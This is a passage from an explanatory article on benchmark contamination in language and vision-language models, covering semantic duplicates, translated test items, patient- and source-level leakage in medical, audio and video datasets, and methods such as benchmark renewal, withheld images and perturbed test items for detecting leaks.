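Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. To check MuSR, they used True Detective, another set of mysteries, where accuracy stayed at about 28%. Random guessing on True Detective scores about 24%, so the benchmark may be too hard for this model to show any improvement. To check ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions, not logic puzzles. To check MBPP, they used HumanEval, where training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so that gain wasn't shallow.

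### A realistic dose

The training data in those experiments consisted almost entirely of duplicates. A second set of experiments mixed duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at a rate the researchers consider natural. They estimated this rate from MBPP, where 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a test item were duplicates. That gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples.

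In one run, 500 of 10,000 clean examples were replaced with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each item. Another run used exact copies instead. The table shows accuracy on seen and unseen items after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Clean data: seen / unseen | With semantic duplicates: seen / unseen | With exact copies: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5% / 51.0% | 69.4% / 62.4% | 75.5% / 51.2% |
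| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% / 59.0% | 73.6% / 68.9% | 99.2% / 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3% / 63.3% | 77.6% / 74.7% | 100% / 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo 3, the clean and contaminated models were still equally accurate on these items after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse. Its final score was near chance, which is 50% because each mystery has two suspects.

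The experiment is well controlled, but its proportion of duplicates is realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP. Beginners' Python exercises are very common, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Because the researchers duplicated 125 items at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. At that rate, Olmo 3's two million fine-tuning examples would include 100,000 murder mysteries. The results show what could happen if MuSR's puzzles became as common as programming exercises, but not how much duplicates have already raised any model's MuSR score.

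All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger models is unknown. Neither the training data nor the tests contained images.

### Translated test items

Word searches miss translated test items, a limitation *K2-Horizon* acknowledges in its own search, but a model that reads both languages can still learn the answers from them. Yang and colleagues trained the larger of their Llama 2 models on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions. It scored 93.7% on the English originals when only the questions were in Chinese, and 80.9% when the answer options were too.

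In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately overtrained two models on test sets translated into seven languages, then scored the models in English.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After, worst to best language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 65.3% (German) to 80.6% (Spanish) |
| MMLU | Qwen1.5 7B | 60.1% | 62.0% (Korean) to 77.5% (Spanish) |
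| MathQA | Llama 3 8B | 42.0% | 81.7% (Korean) to 95.1% (French) |
| MathQA | Qwen1.5 7B | 39.0% | 77.0% (Japanese) to 90.4% (French) |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 46.2% (Korean) to 79.9% (Italian) |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen1.5 7B | 64.2% | 52.6% (Korean) to 84.0% (Chinese) |

Accuracy rose most on MathQA, perhaps because numbers look the same in every language. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell in seven of the fourteen cases. Yao and colleagues suggest that poor translations caused the drops, since they used Llama 3 8B itself as the translator.

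Translation benchmarks have a related problem. FLORES-200 contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines how training on some language pairs raises scores on unseen pairs with the same target language. A model that has memorised the Spanish sentence from an English–Spanish pair may be able to reproduce it when given the Swahili version as the source.

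Translations made up less than 2% of the confirmed duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They may be more common in training sets that cover many languages, and multilingual embeddings can find them with fairly little compute.

### Redrawn charts, changed numbers and synthetic data

Few studies have measured semantic duplicates in image-text data. The most direct measurements come from Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. They had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each test question and kept the one that shared the fewest 5-grams with the original. They fine-tuned two vision-language models on these paraphrases, paired with the original images. The table gives accuracy on the original questions after three training passes, for the runs that updated the whole language model but not the vision encoder. RealWorldQA consists of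 questions about photographs, such as street scenes.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on original questions | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, RealWorldQA | 52.1% | 70.9% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, MMStar | 37.8% | 55.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, RealWorldQA | 70.5% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, MMStar | 62.0% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

Training on paraphrases raised test scores about as much as training on the original questions. The joint rule from the previous section would leave most of these paraphrases in the training data. The models seem to have memorised answers rather than learned to read pictures. When Park and colleagues altered the RealWorldQA images so that a different answer became correct, the Qwen model trained on paraphrases scored 54.3%, compared with 71.6% before that training.

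This experiment left the images unchanged, so it doesn't cover document E, whose chart was redrawn. A redrawn chart is harder to find because the judge receives only the pairs that the search selects, and a bar chart and a line chart of the same numbers can have quite different image embeddings. Searching by question doesn't help much when the question is generic. A developer could instead extract the numbers from each chart and compare the tables, which would find E however its chart was drawn.

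When a diagram is reused with different numbers, it's unclear whether the problem is still the same. Yang and colleagues found a GSM-8K test problem about Emil's age that differs from a training problem about Diane's in little except the names and ages. They suspect that training on such pairs teaches a fixed solution and not how to solve other problems, but they leave open whether it counts as contamination. Xin didn't count such pairs as leaks, but the judge in the Olmo 3 search usually would have.

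Variants of test items with pictures are easy to produce in bulk. *DynaMath* (2024) describes a benchmark of 501 mathematics questions, each written as a program that generates new versions. For 470 of them, the program also draws a new picture from randomly chosen values. Training data made with these programs could cover every question type in the benchmark without including a single test item.

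It is uncertain whether this would raise the score. Park and colleagues also used NaturalBench, which pairs photographs of similar scenes under altered conditions. They trained LLaVA on one photograph from each pair and tested it on the other. In one run, accuracy rose to 98.6% on the training photographs but fell from 65.9% to 53.1% on the test photographs. Narrow training on a photograph similar to a test item can therefore make a model worse at that item. Training on many versions of each picture might have the opposite effect, since the model couldn't rely on one remembered answer.

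Gains on unseen items can also come from the text alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a language model on some of a visual benchmark's questions and answers, without the images, and tested it on the rest. If such a model does well, the questions contain patterns that reveal answers, such as one option being correct unusually often. A vision-language model trained on duplicates of some items could learn the same patterns and score higher on the others without getting better at interpreting images.

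The evidence on translated image questions is weaker still. In *Beyond English*, Adapa (2026) translated the questions of ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions, into French. LLaVA-1.5 did substantially worse on them than on the English originals, which Adapa attributes largely to memorised English patterns. But the model may understand French less well, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training on translations.

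Developers often create synthetic data by asking a model to write variations on an existing question, or new questions about an existing picture. If the starting point, or seed, is a test item, the variations are semantic duplicates by design. A new question about a COCO photograph can also repeat a test question by chance, just as CodeAlpaca repeated items from HumanEval. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more duplicates in the private training sets of large developers, because deliberate rephrasing has become a common way to produce training data. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the seeds before generating data, which takes far fewer judgements than checking the output.

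### Practice or leakage?

A developer might object that models learn to solve murder mysteries by practising on them. The fine-tuning results partly support this objection. On MuSR, even exact copies helped seen and unseen items equally, so the model can't merely have memorised the culprits. Because the unseen items had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, their 20-point gain must have come from practice on other mysteries, including the worked solutions.

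Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication matters, not mere similarity, because training on similar texts didn't help. This comparison is weak for MuSR because the most similar texts in Olmo 3's data weren't mysteries of this kind. A fairer comparison would use new mysteries that duplicate no test item. The duplicates of the seen half were new mysteries relative to the unseen half, and training on them helped on the unseen half.

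Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more general version of the objection, that developers may no longer aim for models that can handle unfamiliar problems and would rather include every common task in training. On this view, models are useful even if their generalisation is largely shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a valid aim, but reply that developers who pursue it should say openly that they have given up the usual separation between training and test data. They add that a model that fills the gaps between familiar examples, however well, may not be equivalent in practice to one that copes with unfamiliar problems.

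The first reply is more convincing. If a model has practised on thousands of murder mysteries, a high MuSR score is good evidence that it can solve them but poor evidence that it reasons well in general. Practice also distorts comparisons between models. In the second experiment, 500 training examples alone created a gap of 10 to 11 points between the Qwen models on unseen items.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the model's score on a related benchmark where it performs well above chance. Improvement only on the first benchmark would suggest shallow generalisation. A suitable second benchmark can be hard to find, as their own trouble with True Detective and ARC-Challenge shows.

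For images, the functional definition needs a limit. A model that has learned to find the tallest bar in one chart can do so in most others, so the definition, read literally, would count every bar chart with such a question as a leak. Under a workable rule for charts, the developer would remove a training document if it contains the test chart's numbers and asks for the same answer, whatever the design, wording or language. The developer would keep charts with other numbers and disclose any data written to imitate a particular benchmark.

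## Items that share a patient, a video or another source

A brain scan is a stack of images called slices. A slice at eye level looks quite different from one near the top of the skull, and a benchmark can ask different questions about them, so searches for similar images or problems won't reliably match the two. Some researchers still consider it a leak when one slice is in the training data and the other is in the test set, because both come from the same patient. They say the same of clips from one video, pages from one document or photographs of one plant.

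A model can learn to recognise the source of an image instead of the condition it is meant to detect. If it learns that a particular brain belongs to someone with Alzheimer's disease, it can correctly label any other slice of that brain without having learned what the disease looks like.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, demonstrated this with scans of 200 people from OASIS, a public collection. They gave each person a random label, "patient" or "healthy", so the scans contained no information about the labels. When they divided the slices at random between training and test sets, three neural networks still labelled 94–96% of the test slices correctly, because the networks had learned which label went with which person. When they put all of a person's slices in the same set, accuracy fell to 49–53%, about the same as guessing.

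### Splitting by slice and by patient

Yagis and colleagues ran the same comparison with real diagnoses, using eight slices per person. The table gives the range across the three networks.

| Dataset | People | Diagnosis | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 200 | Alzheimer's | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| OASIS, small samples | 34 | Alzheimer's | 54–57% | 99% |
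| ADNI | 200 | Alzheimer's | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| PPMI | 200 | Parkinson's | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Versilia | 34 | Parkinson's | 43–54% | 93–98% |

For Parkinson's disease, the networks did no better than guessing on new people but appeared nearly perfect when the data were split by slice. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted, often reaching 100% accuracy on the training slices. Better training might have raised accuracy on new people and narrowed the gaps between the two splits.

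The gap is smaller when the task is easier. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They found no identical images, and they kept the test-set sizes and the mix of tumours the same for both kinds of split. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the three types, was 92–95% with a split by patient and 97–98% with a split by slice. Splitting by slice raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, but this cut the measured error rate by more than half.

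Li and Oluwadare also tried to isolate the cause. They kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the same patients or slices of the same tumour type from different patients. Adding slices from the same patients gave accuracies 0.2 to 5.9 points higher than adding slices from different patients, but only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient share a brain, a scanner and a tumour location, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of these.

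The networks clearly used more than the tumour, though. Balanced accuracy was still about 80–93% with the tumour hidden, compared with 36–48% when only the tumour was visible. Masked images look unlike anything in the training data, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Splitting by group

The remedy is to treat everything from one source as a group:

1. Identify the source of each item, such as a patient number, video ID, recording session or location.
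2. Assign each group as a whole to the training, validation or test split.
3. Search across the splits with hashes and embeddings for pairs from the same source that the metadata failed to link.
4. Merge the groups that such pairs connect, and assign the merged groups again.

Suppose a dataset contains ten patients with twenty slices each, and five of the patients have a disease. If a random 40 of the 200 slices form the test set, each patient has about four slices in the test set and sixteen in the training data, so a model that only recognises patients scores close to 100%. A split by patient puts all the slices from one ill and one healthy patient in the test set, and those from the other eight patients in the training data. The same model then scores about 50%, no better than chance.

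Both test sets contain 40 slices, but the second covers only two people. A model that misjudges a patient will probably get most of that patient's slices wrong, so the slices aren't independent evidence. For n slices, with m from each patient, the effective number is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the results for two slices of the same patient. If ρ is 0.5, the 40 slices are worth 40 / 10.5, or about four independent ones. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The developer trains five models, each tested on a different pair of patients, so that every patient serves as a test case once. The 200 results are then worth about 19 independent ones. Li and Oluwadare allowed for this dependence by resampling whole patients when they calculated confidence intervals.

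The third step matters because a group label may not identify the true source. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) examines a dataset in which each sound clip was its own group, so no group could appear in both the training and test sets. But five pairs of training and test clips came from the same long recording of laughter, offset from each other by a second or two. Another dataset contained 13 pairs with identical waveforms but different file hashes.

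A search can't replace the metadata, however, because it may miss different slices of one brain and match slices of different brains. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, tried a difference hash on a set of chest X-rays in which stricter checks had found no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images. They switched to comparing small grey versions of the images pixel by pixel, requiring a correlation of at least 0.98, and this flagged none.

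### How wide should a group be?

Putting different patients in the training and test splits may not prevent leakage if they were treated at the same hospital. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Many of the slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive whose barcodes identify the hospital, patient and slide. In the WSI-Bench benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients also appear in the training split. Another benchmark, WSI-VQA, shares no patients between its splits, but every hospital in its test split is also in its training split.

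Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and embeddings preserve these differences. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on embeddings from two pathology networks. The classifiers identified the hospital almost perfectly. They also identified the right patient 14% of the time with one network and 20% with the other, which is 45 and 65 times the rate from guessing.

It's less clear how much this raises scores. One published model was 3 to 8 points more accurate on patients from its training data than on other patients. But the groups of other patients had only 14 to 58 items each, and the standard error with 36 items is about 8 points. The four comparisons also overlap, so their agreement adds little evidence.

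The right group depends on what the developer wants to claim. A hospital that will use a model on its own future patients needs to test it on new patients, while a claim that the model works at any hospital requires test data from new hospitals.

Plant disease datasets can share an entire image collection as a source. New Plant Diseases, for example, contains the PlantVillage grape images. But exact copies don't explain all the near-perfect scores that Canoski and colleagues found across collections. PDR2018, also photographed under controlled conditions, shares only 89 exact images with PlantVillage, about 3% of its total, yet a model trained on either scored at least 99% on the other. Edited copies or similar photography could explain these scores, or the task may be easy under controlled conditions.

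The PlantVillage model scored 16.7% on GVLiD, a set of photographs taken in vineyards, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four categories. Its near-perfect results on the controlled collections are therefore poor evidence of how it would do in a vineyard.

Canoski and colleagues also cut 13,852 small regions from 490 vineyard photographs. They kept all the regions from one photograph in the same split because these share lighting and often show the same plant. By contrast, *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of waste sorting, none of which kept photographs of the same object together. Twenty split the data by image, and nine didn't describe the split.

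### Videos and sound recordings

To match videos, a program can take one frame per second and compute an embedding for each. If a ten-second test clip comes from 2:10 in a training video, its first frame matches the one at 2:10, the next the one at 2:11, and so on. A single match may be only a black screen or a title card, so the program should look for several matches with the same time offset. This method finds trimmed and recompressed copies. But two different scenes from the same film share no frames, so linking them usually requires a title or video ID.

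*Redirecting Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports a search, using only file hashes, for videos shared by the training data and MVBench, a video benchmark. The search found five, with different questions about them in the two datasets. Removing the five affected items changed one model's accuracy from 65.03% to 65.01%. Five items out of 4,000 could hardly have changed the score, but the search would have missed recompressed copies and other clips from the same footage. Of the 33 models compared in *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, 15 have disclosed training data that overlap with at least one of its tasks, and seven don't give enough detail to tell.

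The usual method for sound is audio fingerprinting. A program measures how strong each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the peaks. It then hashes small combinations of peaks, such as two frequencies and the time between them, and looks the hashes up in a table. As with video, the matches must line up in time. If one hash occurs 2 seconds into the test clip and 47 seconds into a training recording, then a hash 3.5 seconds into the clip should match one 48.5 seconds into the recording. Peaks usually survive compression and moderate noise, so fingerprints can identify a short excerpt of a long recording.

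Weck and Serra (2023), in *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training*, applied this method to SoundDesc, a set of 32,979 recordings from the BBC's sound effects archive used to test whether a model can find the recording that fits a written description. They found 3,601 matching pairs, including excerpts and partial overlaps, and removed the 1,388 training files that matched a validation or test file. This lowered the share of test descriptions for which the model ranked the right recording first from 31.3% to 26.6%. For test recordings with duplicates, the share fell from 52.2% to 21.6%. Removing the same number of training files at random lowered the overall share only to about 30%.

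Weck and Serra then grouped recordings with the same date, recordist and topic, such as all the sounds that one person recorded at a camel market on one day. With this split, the model ranked the right recording first 20.4% of the time, compared with 27.3% when only duplicates were kept together. They suggest that models had benefited from shared background noise and similar traces of the recording session. But grouping also puts more recordings that resemble each other into the same test set, which makes the right one harder to pick out and may explain part of the drop.

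Embeddings can also find copies of sounds. *EvA* (2026) used them to compare three audio benchmarks with 79,555 training clips from AudioSet, a collection of sounds from YouTube videos. Researchers listened to pairs at different levels of similarity and confirmed duplicates only in one benchmark, MMAU, and only at a cosine similarity of 0.80 or more.

Many audio datasets draw on the same archives. *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) counts 23 based on YouTube and 21 based on Freesound, a site where people share recordings. WavCaps, a widely used training set of captioned sounds, draws on both. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) reports that WavCaps contains 173 of the 975 test clips in AudioCaps (17.7%) and 638 of the 1,045 evaluation clips in Clotho (61.0%), based on matching YouTube IDs for AudioCaps and filenames for Clotho. The paper asserts that the overlap inflates scores but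 doesn't measure the effect. Some developers remove the Clotho recordings from WavCaps before training, as in *Estimated Audio-Caption Correspondences Improve Language-Based Audio Retrieval* (2024).

### Small groups and missing metadata

Grouping can leave test sets small or uneven. If a rare disease affects three patients in a dataset, a split by patient may leave none of them in the test set. Even in Li and Oluwadare's data, where each of the five test sets had 45 to 48 patients, the number of slices ranged from 542 to 679. Developers can choose groups so that each split has a similar mix of diagnoses, and use cross-validation to test every patient. They can also average the results by patient, so that patients with many slices don't count more than others. A split by slice puts more patients in the test set, but only by testing the model on people it has already seen.

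Grouping can't fix a dataset in which each diagnosis comes from a different source. In the most widely used collection that Vangala and colleagues examined, the healthy scans came from one source and the tumour scans from others. A simple model that used only file properties, such as size and compression settings, distinguished the two with 95.9% balanced accuracy. Moving the healthy source to the test set would leave no healthy scans for training, so the only real solution is to collect both kinds of scan from the same places.

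The more serious objection is that nobody may know where the items came from. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review, notes that public image collections may lack the information needed to tell patients apart. Sometimes developers can recover it. The collection with the separate healthy source has no patient numbers, but Vangala and colleagues matched its images to an earlier release that does. They traced 201 of the 1,600 test images, and 192 of these (95.5%) shared a patient with the training split. None of the healthy scans matched, because they weren't part of that release.

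Vangala and colleagues also found that removing 460 near-identical test images left accuracy almost unchanged. The remaining test images could still share patients with the training data, so this result doesn't show that leaks are harmless here.

Where no original release exists, dates, names and locations can stand in for a source ID. Weck and Serra could group only 12,444 of their recordings this way, because the rest lacked the necessary details. Even recorded IDs can be ambiguous. In Li and Oluwadare's data, some patient numbers differ only in a final letter and might belong to the same person. It's usually better to merge two groups when the link between them is uncertain, since a wrong merge only leaves less flexibility in splitting the data, while a missed link can put the same source in both training and test sets. But merging every weak match can chain unrelated patients into one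 enormous group.

Benchmark builders can spare others this work by publishing the source of every item, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Developers could then exclude those sources from their training data. One pathology training set, SlideInstruction+, shares no patients with any of the four benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues checked, but it includes about a tenth of the hospitals in three of those benchmarks.

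## New test items and tests on the finished model

Every search described so far requires access to the training data. Some researchers think filtering can't be relied on at all. They propose writing new test items and testing finished models for signs of memorisation.

The best argument for new test items and tests on the finished model is that the people who most need to check the training data usually can't. Many developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to take any decontamination on trust. Developers can filter only against existing benchmarks because, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, nobody preparing training data can predict which items future benchmarks will use. The next web crawl may also pick up a benchmark that is clean today, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns. Even with full access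 to the training data, no filter catches every semantic duplicate.

### Renewing a benchmark automatically

*MMBench-Live* describes a system that rebuilds MMBench, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about images, from recent pictures. It works in five steps:

1. A program lists MMBench's tasks, such as reading text or comparing positions, and the visual patterns that recur in each. Many questions about spatial relations, for example, use maps.
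2. The program collects images from chosen websites, from Google image searches limited to the past year, and from recent uploads to Flickr.
3. A vision-language model checks the first ten results of each search. If fewer than seven suit the task, a language model rewrites the search terms and the program tries again, for at most three rounds.
4. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write candidate questions, each with an answer and a plan for working it out from the image.
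5. Specialised programs carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating depth or reading text. A language model that has no access to the image answers the question from their output. The system keeps the question only if this answer matches the original one.

A renewal costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. The first one produced about 5,900 questions, and people who checked samples found 96.06% of the answers correct. At that rate, about 230 answers in the full set are wrong. The best two of the six models tested scored 83.10% and 83.04%, a difference of about four questions, so these errors could easily determine which model ranks first.

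The system also restricts only an image's upload date. Websites often repost old pictures, so a photograph uploaded last month may have been in training data for years. Searching known training sets for the images would still be useful.

The researchers looked for memorisation by comparing Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its answers to the original questions and to paraphrases of them. Greater confidence on the originals may mean that the model was trained on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.012 for MMBench and 0.006 for the new questions. But Qwen2.5-VL can't have been trained on the new questions, because it is older than GPT-5 Mini, which helped write them. The difference of 0.006 must have another cause, such as awkward wording in the paraphrases, and that cause may also explain about half of the difference on MMBench.

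New items may be easier or harder than the old ones. The researchers built a second version using Qwen models instead of GPT-5 Mini to describe the tasks and collect the images. On questions about details of a single object, InstructBLIP, an older model, scored 60.1% on the first version and 48.9% on the second. The top model also changed, from Qwen2.5-VL on the GPT-based version to Qwen3-VL on the Qwen-based one, perhaps because the researchers had used Qwen3-VL to help choose the images.

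The usual reply is that scores can change as long as the benchmark still ranks models correctly. The rank correlation between MMBench and its replacement was 0.83, where 1 means the same order, which is encouraging but based on only six models. For individual tasks, the correlation was 0.43. Scores from different versions therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking, and a developer who wants to measure progress has to run the old and new models on the same version. Replacing only the leaked items, as researchers did with the CIFAR image collections, changes less of the benchmark but requires searching for them.

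### New claims about old facts

Fact-checking benchmarks are easy to renew because professional fact-checkers publish new verdicts every day. *VeriTaS*, for example, has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, some with images or video, and adds more every quarter. A model has to find evidence online and decide whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Claims published after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends, should be new to it.

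*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. The researchers counted a claim as potentially contaminated if the model already knew the evidence that human fact-checkers had used. To measure this, they asked each of six models to write a fact-checking article from memory. GPT-4o Mini then extracted the pieces of evidence from this article and the human one. A program paired pieces from the two lists to maximize their total similarity, then divided this total by the number of pieces in the human article.

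If the human article contains three pieces of evidence and the model's article has counterparts for two of them, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is (0.9 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.53. A third counterpart with a similarity of 0.5 would raise it to 0.7. He and colleagues required a claim to pass a threshold of 0.6 on each of two embedding models and a threshold of 0.25 on a measure of word overlap.

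Between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims did, depending on the model. Many were new claims about old facts. One concerned an American law from 1986, and another a fireworks display that an English town cancelled in 2022 to avoid disturbing a walrus. A third was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 run for the Senate, which a model can reject if it knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

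He and colleagues then let the models search the web and compared their results on the flagged claims with those on the rest. They used Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts.

| Model | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged claims | Macro-F1, other claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 23.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 8.6 |
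| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 29.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% | 10.3 |

He and colleagues conclude that contamination raised Macro-F1 by up to 11.34 points. This figure is the gap between flagged claims and the rest, not the inflation of the overall score. The inflation formula from the first section applies to accuracy but not to Macro-F1, which isn't a simple average over claims. Qwen3.5 had the largest accuracy gap, 10.88 points, and 29.3% of its claims were flagged, so its overall accuracy was about 3.2 points higher than its accuracy on the unflagged claims. For DeepSeek, the difference was about 1 point.

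It is also uncertain how much of the gap comes from prior knowledge. Both groups come from the same quarter and are similar in topic and style, which rules out some other explanations. But claims may be easier to check when well-known facts can settle them. The models ran fewer exploratory searches for flagged claims, which fits either explanation.

The flags are imprecise. Two experts labelled 180 claims, and the embedding measures agreed with them 76% and 82% of the time. GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, had more flagged claims than GPT-5.2, whose data ends in August 2025. So the scores probably also reflect how closely a model's writing resembles a typical fact-checking article.

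Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from first place on the flagged claims to fourth on the others. But each model had its own set of flagged claims, so neither ranking compares the models on the same claims. He and colleagues therefore also scored all six models on the 154 claims that no measure had flagged for any model. DeepSeek came first with 55.9%, although a third of the score depends on the only 19 claims that were true.

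A date filter is therefore a weak guarantee for questions of fact. A better check is to ask the model for evidence about each claim before it can search, then drop the claims for which it already has enough evidence.

### Keeping the test private

A benchmark's publisher can also keep the test items secret, which protects them from web crawlers unless they leak. Often the publisher releases the images and questions but keeps the answers private and scores submissions on a server, as with COCO. The images can still enter training data, and a developer could pay people to write the missing answers. Keeping everything private prevents this, but testers still have to give the model the questions. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could store it.

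Secrecy also makes a benchmark hard to audit, because outsiders can't look for wrong answers or ambiguous questions, or check whether the supposedly private images are already online. Secret labels can lead researchers to use public data instead. Song and colleagues used the validation sets of COCO and NoCaps, another collection of captioned photographs, because the test labels weren't public.

Publishers can partly answer this objection by letting an independent auditor inspect the items and by releasing each set once a replacement is ready. If they also publish a cryptographic hash of the set in advance, anyone can later confirm that the publishers released the same set they used.

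### Withholding the image

The other remedy is to test the finished model, which requires neither its training data nor new test items. The simplest test, described earlier, is to have the model answer without seeing the picture.

Chen and colleagues turned this into two measurements in 2024. They scored a vision-language model with images (S_v) and without them (S_wv), and also scored the language model it was built from on the same text (S_t):

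multimodal gain = S_v − S_wv

multimodal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

The gain measures how much the images help. The leakage measures how much better the model became at answering without images while it trained on images and text. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without them, a gain of only 1.2 points. Its underlying language model scored 25.7%, so the leakage was 17.9 points.

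Much of that leakage may not have been memorisation. The language models sometimes refused to answer or used the wrong format, and training on questions and answers fixes both problems. When Chen and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, the underlying model's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1%. Measured from that higher score, the leakage is 8.5 points, less than half the earlier figure.

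Chen and colleagues also used the idea to build MMStar. They had eight language models answer 22,401 questions from six benchmarks without the images, and dropped every question that more than two of the models got right. This left 11,607 questions, from which reviewers chose 1,500. Without images, 22 language models scored between 7% and 26% on MMStar, where random guessing scores about 25%. But all the questions came from public benchmarks, so a later model could have trained on any of them.

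### Reordering the options and hiding words in captions

Song and colleagues developed MM-Detect, which changes a test item in ways that shouldn't affect a model that can work out the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the correct one moves, and a model that has memorised "B" will be wrong.

The program translates each caption into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. For example, "A man rides a bike through the woods" might become "A man cycles in the forest". The program then hides important words in both versions, and the model has to fill them in, given the photograph. A model that has memorized the original caption may supply "woods" in the first version but miss "forest" in the second.

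In both tests, a drop in accuracy from the original items to the altered ones is the sign of a leak. To check the tests, Song and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B with leaked items in its fine-tuning data. They inserted either 1,340 ScienceQA test questions or 1,000 captioned NoCaps images early, midway or late in training.

| Benchmark | Average rise in score from the leak | Change on altered items, clean model | Change on altered items, contaminated models |
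|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 9.0 points | about 0 | −2.1 to −3.4 points |
| NoCaps | 5.2 points | −0.9 points | −3.4 to −6.1 points |

All six contaminated models lost more than the clean one, and the losses grew as Song and colleagues raised the share of leaked items from 10% to 50% and 100%. But the drop greatly understates the leak's effect on ScienceQA, where the contaminated models still scored 5.9 points higher than the clean model on the reordered questions. About two thirds of the gain remained after the shuffling, probably because these models had memorised the content of the answers as well as their positions.

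The results are less convincing for models whose training data is unknown. Song and colleagues describe a drop of 0.2 to 1.6 points on multiple-choice questions as minor leakage. Yet when they shuffled the ScienceQA test questions for the published LLaVA-1.5 7B, 10.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 11.8% from wrong to right. With that many answers changing, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance alone will often produce a drop in the range they call minor leakage.

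The caption test has a similar problem. The published LLaVA-1.5 7B lost 2.4 points on NoCaps, a drop that Song and colleagues classify as partial leakage. Their own reproduction of the same model, which served as the clean baseline, lost 0.9 points.

Reordering the answer options lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 5.3 points on 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training split, a drop of nearly five standard errors. This is strong evidence that the order of the options affects its answers, but a model can also prefer certain positions for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Developers can also prevent the drop by shuffling the options during training, which leaves the leaked questions in the data.

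### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues alter the image instead. Suppose a test item shows a road sign with a speed limit of 35 and asks for the limit. Their method produces a similar picture with a limit of 45, so a model that has memorised "35" gets it wrong. The method has five steps:

1. Choose one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. Give GPT-4o the image, the question, and the old and new answers. It writes a detailed description of a picture in which the new answer would be correct.
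3. Extract the outlines of the original picture. An image generator draws a new picture from the description while following these outlines, which preserves the layout.
4. Discard any picture that doesn't clearly support exactly one answer.
5. Score the model on the original items and on their altered versions. If it does worse on the altered ones, treat it as contaminated.

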